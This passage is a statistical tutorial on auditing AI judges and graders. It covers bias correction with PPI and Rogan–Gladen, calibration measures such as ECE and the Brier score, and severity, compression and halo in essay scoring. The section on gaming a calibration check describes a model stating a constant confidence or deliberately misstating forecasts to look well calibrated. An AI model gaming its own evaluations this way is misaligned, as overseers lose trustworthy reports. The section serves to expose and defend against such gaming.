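In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for pass/fail verdicts. They then estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and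 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, out of a possible 100.

PPI++ clearly did better, but that doesn't show that the judges were useful. The samples had only about 41 to 49 human votes, and the ordinary standard-error formula would give intervals of roughly 24 to 26 points from those votes alone. With J between 0.14 and 0.46, the judges seem to have added nothing.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a way to predict this. If m of the N items have human labels, the effective number of labels is m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. In the running example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 291 human labels alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it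 is below 0.2.

Results on real data are mixed. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) corrected a judge that was off by about 13 points and got intervals 16% to 20% narrower than with human labels alone. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), the intervals were 2% to 12% wider than with human labels alone. The AI judges in that study predicted human ratings no better than a simple model based on the words in each response.

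Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. The sample must be random and exclude any items used to adjust the judge's prompt, since the judge would look more accurate on those items than it is elsewhere. The correction is needed even when the judge and humans agree well. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores raised the most false alarms when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge with a small bias produces a small but very steady difference, which then turns out to be statistically significant.

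Rogan–Gladen keeps one advantage, because its labels can be reused when the share of correct work changes. Suppose the labels come from last month, when 75% of the work was correct and the judge's errors cancelled. This month only 50% is correct, and the judge passes 60%. PPI subtracts last month's average error, which was zero, and gives 60%. PPI++ gives about 66%, because it starts from last month's human pass rate. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

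### Judges near chance

A judge with a J of zero passes correct and incorrect work equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about θ. When J is close to zero, Rogan–Gladen greatly magnifies any error in its inputs. For the judge with a J of 0.16, a one-point error in the pass rate moves the corrected estimate by about 6 points. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a judge that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of work produced Rogan–Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. PPI++ gives a poor judge little weight and relies on the human labels instead.

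Overall accuracy doesn't reliably reveal this problem. If 90% of the work is correct, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a J of zero. Auditors should report sensitivity and specificity separately, with an interval for each.

### Error rates that differ between systems

Someone comparing two AI systems would like to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct both pass rates. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between them but keep its direction. Correcting with shared rates when the true rates differ can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the pass rates uncorrected.

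*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three AI judges' verdicts with the results of each project's tests, using attempted fixes by 35 AI coding agents for 250 real software issues. The judges didn't see the test results. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed fixes, depending on the agent. Judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a stronger agent, even among failed fixes for the same issue. Stronger agents' failed fixes may look more convincing, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

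For 20 pairs of successive versions, Li then corrected each new version's pass rate with the error rates measured on the old one. This raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, because the correction divides by J. GPT-5 mini's typical error rates imply a J of about 0.2, so if the judge passes 3 points more of the new version's work than the old error rates predict, the correction turns those 3 points into about 15.

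The corrected result can even rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

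Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the systems before sharing labels, but sharing can mislead even when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap of 9 points.

Labelling each system's own output avoids the shared assumption, but it requires more labels, and small samples remain a problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two experimental conditions separately, and the difference between them fell from 11.3 points to 3.2. The difference was 7.0 points according to the study's main rater, itself a language model. The paper concludes that 48 calibration items per condition are too few to support a precise figure.

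To compare successive versions of a system, Li favours labelling both versions' output on the same tasks and using PPI++. This gives valid confidence intervals, but with 80 labelled tasks they were only 5% narrower than those from the labels alone. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is little difference for the judge to predict, and most of the evidence has to come from the labels.

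### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give impossible values. The example judge's expected pass rate should be between 30% and 90%, so an observed rate of 25% gives a corrected rate of −8%. Either chance moved the observed rate or the estimated error rates are wrong for the work being judged.

A corrected rate can be impossible because the calibration sample is too small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one catalogue of films rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. More data doesn't always prevent this. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) corrected 35 accuracy figures for AI judges, and 30 of them came out above 100%. For 28 of those, the entire confidence interval was above 100%, which rules out chance. The paper had measured the error rates on a full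 set of test cases and applied them to easier subsets.

Many programs change corrected pass rates below 0% to 0% and those above 100% to 100%. This hides the best available sign that the calibration sample doesn't match the work being judged. The same mismatch can produce a wrong value between 0 and 100%, which nobody would notice, so an auditor who sees an impossible estimate should also distrust plausible ones from the same calibration.

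### A gate that flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to fail conversations that went wrong. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, it failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, including some involving the shopping cart or order confirmation.

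Here p is the share of conversations that the gate flags as defective, and sensitivity is the share of defective conversations that it catches. When p is zero, the estimator's numerator is q0 − 1, which is zero or negative. The corrected defect rate is then at most zero if the gate does better than chance, however many defects people have found. If the gate never flags a quality problem, its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, so J is zero and the formula is zero divided by zero.

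The AI judge behind the gate had flagged many of the problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring form had only three headings: the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. A correct heading would not have changed the gate's results, because the gate didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond, or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate reported 121 failures, and in every one the agent had not responded.

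A low failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the gate measures. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate catches about a fifth of defects and flags 10% of conversations, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%. They present this range only as an illustration. They never measured the gate's specificity, they estimated the one-fifth figure by counting recurring types of defect instead of defective conversations, and their simulated customers made unusually difficult requests.

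PPI++ better handles a gate that flags nothing in either the random labelled sample or the rest. The bracketed term in its formula is then zero, so the estimate is the defect rate that people found in the labelled sample. That rate may still be too low, because people can miss defects. When two people independently checked 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and both found defects in only 8 of the same conversations.

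## Checking stated probabilities against outcomes

Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, a stated probability usually can't be marked right or wrong from a single outcome. If a judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct and the answer is wrong, the judge may still be calibrated, because about one in ten such answers should be wrong. An auditor therefore has to check many of these judgments together. If the judge is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates at 90% will be correct, about 60% of those it rates at 60%, and so on.

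### From statements to a reliability diagram

The auditor collects the stated probabilities, ideally before anyone knows the outcomes, and later records a 1 for each statement that proved true and a 0 for each that didn't. The auditor then sorts the statements into bins of similar probability and compares each bin's average probability with its observed frequency, the share of its statements that were true.

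Suppose an AI makes 200 claims at 90%, and 150 of them are true. If the AI were calibrated, we would expect about 180 to be true, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2, assuming the claims are independent. The shortfall of 30 is about 7 standard deviations, too large to plausibly be luck. If the claims came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would reduce this to about 5 standard deviations, which is still too large. But if the AI had made only 20 independent claims and 15 were true, the observed frequency would also be 75%, and a calibrated AI would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time.

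Testing each bin separately creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten bins and a 5% false-positive rate in each, a calibrated AI would fail in at least one bin about 40% of the time. Starting with a single test of the total number of true statements is safer. The expected total is the sum of the stated probabilities, and its variance is the sum of p(1 − p).

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points form a flatter line, below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones.

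In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 that turned out to be unsuitable. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 over about three weeks.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
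|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its stated probabilities add up to about 54, the number a calibrated model would solve on average. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated model would have about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of solving nine or fewer. The model chose the conjectures itself, but that doesn't explain the shortfall, because a calibrated model's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time even when it uses those forecasts to choose the conjectures. The study can't be used to assess the model's calibration below 50%.

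### Why a correct average is not enough

Calibration in the large compares the average stated probability with the overall frequency, so it needs only totals. For the conjectures, the average stated probability was 61.7% and the overall frequency was 10.3%. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a version of this check for AI judges in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They fit a curve that predicts a more trusted grader's labels from a judge's scores, then check on a small labelled sample from each new system whether the predictions are right on average. A curve fitted to one system's answers also worked for three others, but it overrated a deliberately unhelpful system by 0.31. The trusted grader was GPT-5, so the check measures agreement with another model.

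A forecaster can be badly calibrated even when its average forecast matches the overall frequency of events. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance to half of the events, and 70% of those happen. It assigns a 10% chance to the other half, and 30% of those happen. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50%, because the errors in the two halves cancel.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this cancelling by ignoring the direction of each bin's error:

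ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total, p̄_b is the bin's average forecast and ȳ_b is its observed frequency. Both halves are off by 20 points, so the ECE is 0.20. For the conjectures, the ECE is 0.513, almost equal to the overall gap, because the model was overconfident in every bin.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0. In the 90% half, the 70% of forecasts where the event happened score 0.1² = 0.01 and the other 30% score 0.9² = 0.81, which averages to 0.25. The 10% half also averages 0.25. A forecaster that answered 50% to everything would get the same score.

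Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n_b/N)(p̄_b − ȳ_b)², the average squared calibration error. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b/N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall frequency. It is high when the forecaster puts likely and unlikely events in different bins.
- Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ). It depends only on the questions and is largest when half the events happen.

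| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 10%; 70% and 30% come true | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always states 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States 70% or 30%, correctly | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| States 100% or 0%, always right | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster's probabilities contain some information about the events, but its exaggeration worsens its score by exactly as much as that information improves it. If it replaced every 90% with 70% and every 10% with 30%, its score would fall to 0.21.

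The same calculation on the table of conjectures gives 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. The actual Brier score is 0.351, and the small difference comes from variation within bins. A forecaster that stated 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093, so most of the model's error comes from the level of its probabilities. The model did better at ranking the conjectures. It gave a solved conjecture a higher probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But only nine conjectures were solved, so the 95% interval for that figure is roughly 52% to 91% by a standard approximation. Some of the conjectures also shared a proof strategy, which makes the figure even less certain.

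### Gaming a calibration check

The forecaster that always answers 50% has a perfect ECE, but its forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. The trick works at any base rate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model has an ECE of zero if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though that confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A developer who knows that a model gets 79% of a test right could therefore tell it to state 79% every time and report excellent calibration.

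A forecaster that sees each outcome before making the next forecast can use less obvious tricks. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of events in blocks of three, where the first is a coin toss, the second never happens and the third always does. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. The coin tosses usually won't split exactly evenly, so its ECE is slightly above zero. A dishonest forecaster also starts each block with 50%. If the first event happens, it states 50% for the second, knowing that it won't happen. If the first event doesn't happen, it states 50% for the third, knowing that it will. Each block then has two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which comes true, so the forecaster lowers its ECE to zero by lying about events it could predict perfectly.

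Proper scoring rules remove the incentive to do this. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, it should expect a Brier score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating what it believes. A rule like this one, where honesty is the only best strategy, is called strictly proper. The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. The average absolute error |p − y| is not proper, because a forecaster that believes an event is 70% likely should expect an error of 0.42 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as 99%.

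In the three-event example, the dishonest forecaster's Brier score is 0.167 and the honest one's is 0.083. A constant forecast of the base rate has zero resolution.

But the Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. A perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses scores 0.25, while a mediocre forecaster of easy questions may score 0.10. Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure that keeps much of the incentive for honesty and stays close to a pure calibration measure. It averages the calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts, so a forecaster can't know which earlier errors to offset. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) introduces a measure under which honesty is exactly optimal when the forecaster submits all its forecasts at once. For most audits, the Brier score and its three parts are enough.

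Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster can get a better score by choosing easy questions, so a score needs a baseline from the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the Brier skill score, which is the percentage improvement over always forecasting the base rate. The auditor usually calculates the base rate after the outcomes are known, which gives the baseline a small advantage over real forecasters.

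### How well calibrated current systems are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists find the same pattern in people. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

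In one of the sets, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Michael and colleagues calculated the true chances from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Over the whole set, the ECE averaged 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models.

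The pattern matters for audits because a model that is calibrated on a mixture of questions may be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones. If its users mostly ask hard questions, they will see an overconfident model.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place and time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier score, 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing among four options and stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The study calls Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, but its confidence was below its accuracy on all four types of question. Its low Brier score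 also reflects how well it told its right answers from its wrong ones.

Forecasting real events is a harder test, as long as the model hasn't already learned the outcomes in training. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no access to news. On questions settled on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models from versions 4.1 to 4.6 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so their skill scores were only about 11% to 15%. These results may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because three of the four were trained on data from after that date, which could include some of the outcomes. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate.

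Newer models that can search for information do better, though on different questions. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026 and let models search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra's results imply a Brier score of about 0.173, and Claude Opus 5.5's about 0.181. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.236. The two models were almost equally accurate, but Opus 5.5's ECE was nearly twice Astra's (0.110 against 0.058). Search lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models tested.

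The best AI forecasters are now nearly as accurate as expert humans. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. That comparison doesn't show whether events happen as often as either group's probabilities imply.

### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the forecaster that states 90% and 10% has all its forecasts in a single bin, its ECE is zero, because the two errors cancel again. At the other extreme, if every forecast is different and has its own bin, each observed frequency is either 0% or 100%, and splitting the Brier score into components is uninformative. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that reliability then equals the whole Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty,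 whatever the forecasts were.

Even a small change in the number of bins can matter. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. The three diagrams look very different, so an analyst could choose whichever one suited their argument.

Their alternative derives the bins from the data. It sorts the forecasts by probability and puts each in its own bin. Wherever a bin has a higher observed frequency than the next bin up, the method merges the two, and it continues until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Two analysts with the same data will therefore get the same diagram. The method assumes that events with higher stated probabilities are at least as likely to happen as events with lower ones. This is reasonable for most forecasters, but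 the diagram would hide a real reversal.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also show how far a calibrated forecaster's diagram would deviate from the diagonal by chance. They treat the stated probabilities as correct, simulate new outcomes many times, and redraw the diagram each time. The middle 90% of the redrawn diagrams form a band around the diagonal. Points outside the band are evidence of miscalibration, although with many points a few may fall outside by chance. The usual simulation treats outcomes as independent, so the band is too narrow when questions are related.

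Small samples also inflate ECE, because every chance deviation adds to it. With 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average ECE of about 0.06. Astra's 0.058 is compatible with perfect calibration, while Opus 5.5's 0.110 probably reflects real miscalibration. Neither figure is directly comparable to an ECE from thousands of questions, where chance contributes much less.

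Breaking results down by topic makes the samples smaller still. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very low Brier score of 0.036 on entertainment questions, but there were only ten of them. Li and colleagues treat results from any group of fewer than 20 questions as only suggestive.

### Questions without an outcome

Some forecasts never get an outcome, and others get one late. Leaving them out is harmless only if they resemble the forecasts that are checked, and they often don't.

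Suppose an AI gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within a year, and 50 of them happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 25 have happened, and the other 75 are unsettled because they still have six months left. An auditor who counts only the settled questions would find that all 25 events happened, even though the AI gave each a 50% chance. To avoid this error, the auditor should wait until the deadline has passed for the whole group.

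Early rankings can also change simply because more questions resolve. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April, three had dropped below the median as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Forecasting Research's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that systems appear on the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, but on the main one only after 50.

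Models also sometimes give no answer. In two of Wang and colleagues' test settings, Astra gave no forecast for 22 of the 287 questions, mostly political ones that it declined. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut a small model's ECE from 0.185 to 0.128, but the share of questions the model answered also rose from 79% to nearly all, so the two ECE figures cover different sets of questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, so a model can't improve its score by skipping the hardest questions.

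Excluding questions can also affect the result. Of the 13 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues excluded, eight were already solved when the model made its forecasts and five were badly formulated. The model had "solved" two of those five by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. With all 100 conjectures included, the success rate rises from 10.3% to 13% and the ECE falls from 0.513 to 0.494, so the exclusions barely affect the finding that the model was overconfident.

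An auditor who can't recover the missing outcomes can still calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose that 40 of the 200 claims made at 90% can't be checked, and 130 of the other 160 are true. The share of true claims is then between 65%, if all 40 are false, and 85%, if all 40 are true. Even in the best case, only 170 claims are true, about 2.4 standard deviations below the expected 180.

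## Measuring severity, compression and halo in AI graders

Nothing that happens later shows what mark an essay deserved, so researchers usually check an AI grader by comparing its scores with human scores for the same essays. They often summarize the comparison with a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores increase together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A grader can inflate every score and still have a correlation of 1.

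### Why correlation misses inflation

Suppose humans give five essays 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 out of 6, and an AI grader gives each essay one point more. Correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the same grader's average, and the extra point raises the AI's average too, so the correlation is exactly 1. But no essay gets the same score from the AI and the humans, and with a pass mark of 4 the AI passes four essays while the humans pass two. A grader that halved each human score's distance from the average would also have a correlation of 1, though its scores would span only half the range.

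Quadratic weighted kappa, another common statistic, measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements most. A constant shift in scores lowers it, but so do random errors, so a low value doesn't identify the fault. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. About a third of the studies reported a correlation but no weighted kappa, and a correlation can't reveal inflation.

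Correlation and agreement can also hide how severe human examiners are. In the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses a writing exam in German as a foreign language. Two trained raters had a correlation of .66 on 21 essays but gave the same level to only five of them, and the same rater was more generous on all the other 16. Another pair agreed on 12 of 20 essays, with a correlation of .84, but they were the two most severe of the 18 raters, so their agreement didn't show that their ratings were accurate.

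### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician J. M. Linacre set out in 1989, estimates severity directly. It predicts the chance of each score from the essay, the criterion and the grader:

ln(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − β_i − α_j − τ_k

- P_nijk is the probability that essay n gets score k on criterion i from grader j, and P_nij(k−1) is the probability that it gets the next score down.
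- θ_n is the quality of the essay.
- β_i is the difficulty of the criterion, which is high if even good essays rarely get high marks on it.
- α_j is the severity of the grader.
- τ_k is the difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to score k.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the higher score, measured in logits. Suppose a grader is equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4. A grader one logit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give the 4 only 27% of the time.

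The model can separate the terms because they cancel in different comparisons. If two graders score the same essay on the same criterion, subtracting one equation from the other removes θ, β and τ and leaves only the difference in severity. If one grader scores two essays on the same criterion, severity cancels and the difference in quality remains. Software finds the values that make the full set of observed scores most probable. As with the interview reviewers, shared essays have to connect the graders. In the German exam, two raters scored each of the 307 essays, and one extra rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles to connect them.

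The adjustment can be large. Two of the German raters gave almost the same average level, 3.48 and 3.45 on a scale from 2 to 5. The first graded weaker essays, and the model estimates that they would have averaged 3.94 and 3.15 on typical essays. One candidate's average rose from 4.33 to 4.84 after adjustment, enough to move the candidate from the second-highest level to the highest.

The severity scale has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average grader's severity to zero, which hides any leniency that all the graders share. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human raters of summaries and a separate one to AI raters. Severities from separate models like these can't be compared until their scales are linked.

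The model also gives each grader a single severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model assumes every grader ranks the work correctly, however strict the grader is. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that AI graders mark grammar and conventions more harshly than people do. A single severity averages out this difference across criteria unless the analyst adds a term for each combination of grader and criterion.

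### An audit of 12 AI judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models, none of them from the current generation, score 2,377 student essays. The set comprised 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 200 points on each of five criteria, and 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Every judge scored every essay three times, except for one that scored only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew it during the study. When all judges score the same essays, which is called a crossed design, simple averages are enough to compare severity because no judge can have received easier essays. Sunkavalli also fitted a Rasch model, with the human scores as zero, which ranked the judges in the same order as the averages. The audit cost about $460 in API fees.

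These five judges show the range of results on the Portuguese essays:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 |

The most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, while all 12 correlations lay between .47 and .56. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have picked one that marked essays down by 147 points on average. The typical error here is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked them.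 This makes it uncertain where the neutral point between lenient and severe lies, but doesn't affect the 219-point range.

Two trained raters scored every English essay, and their averages differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, but the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the human pair. If several people shared each rater role, their differences would have partly averaged out, making the human gap look too small. Trained raters differed far more in the German exam, where their adjusted averages ranged from 3.00 to 4.23, or 41% of the scale, which is wider than the AI judges' range in any part of the audit.

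The judges' severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese instructions, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity, with a rank correlation of .89. Rewording the English instructions changed the order more, with a correlation of .56. Asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores moved some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. A severity estimate therefore applies to a judge used with a particular prompt and kind of essay.

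Eleven of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays more harshly than humans did, and all 11 remaining judges were harsher on the English ones. Other studies find the opposite. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025), GPT-4 scored science teachers' comments on classroom videos more leniently than three trained humans and an older machine-learning system did. The variance between raters was about 25 times as large for comments on how a teacher had responded to students as for comments on the students' ideas, probably because the first kind needs more interpretation. AI judges of chatbot answers also tend to be generous. An auditor therefore has no reason to assume in advance that a new judge will be harsh or lenient.

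Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data, and some failed. One was that correcting for severity would change which judge agreed best with humans. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a change of only .029 in kappa, and chance alone could produce a change of up to .107. The test could have missed any real change smaller than about .11. Another was that updating a judge to a new version would change its severity but not its agreement with humans.

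### Compression

A judge that compresses the scale is too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. This pattern seems strong in the Portuguese results, where the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Across all essays, the 12 judges averaged 88 points below the human scores. Adding 88 points to every score would leave the strongest essays 128 points too low and the weakest 150 points too high.

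Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. Some essays get the highest human scores partly because their marker was generous, so a second marker would also tend to score the top essays lower, an effect called regression to the mean. To avoid it, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first human rater's score and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors should be unrelated to the sorting. Compression remained for all 11 judges on two of the four essay sets, but it was absent on the third and reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

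Another approach is to compare AI judges with human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, on a collection of essays by English learners, when one human's score was a level higher, a second human's was only about half a level higher on average. So a slope of 0.5 between an AI's scores and one person's could reflect ordinary human disagreement. The AI judges compressed the scale even by that standard.

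### Halo

Many rubrics ask for separate scores for qualities such as grammar, organisation and argument. Halo occurs when a grader forms one overall impression and bases every sub-score on it. A student with poor grammar and a strong argument then gets two middling scores, which are useless as feedback even if the total is right.

Correlated sub-scores don't prove halo, because good writers tend to do well on several criteria at once. Auditors therefore look at residuals, the part of each sub-score left after the Rasch model accounts for essay quality, criterion difficulty and grader severity. If a grader's residuals are still correlated across criteria, something other than the essay's general quality connects them.

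*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) shows that an AI grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores for a trait even if the grader never assessed that trait specifically. When GPT-4.1 gave second-language writers a single overall score, that score correlated at .927 with human scores for complexity. When it was asked to score complexity itself, the correlation was only .848.

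Sunkavalli's planned test found more halo in the AI judges than in trained humans, with an average residual correlation of .26 compared with .15. The difference barely exceeded the plan's required margin of .10. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays and the humans' from two sets of English ones, with different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, and fitted one model per set to all the raters. This time the median judge showed less halo than either human rater on both sets. It had a halo of .19 on one set, compared with .36 and .47 for the humans, and .37 on the other, compared with .53 and .59.

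This reversal doesn't establish that the judges have less halo than people. The same human scores had given values between .00 and .26 in a model without the AI judges, so the measure depends heavily on which graders the model includes. Sunkavalli also ran the second check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

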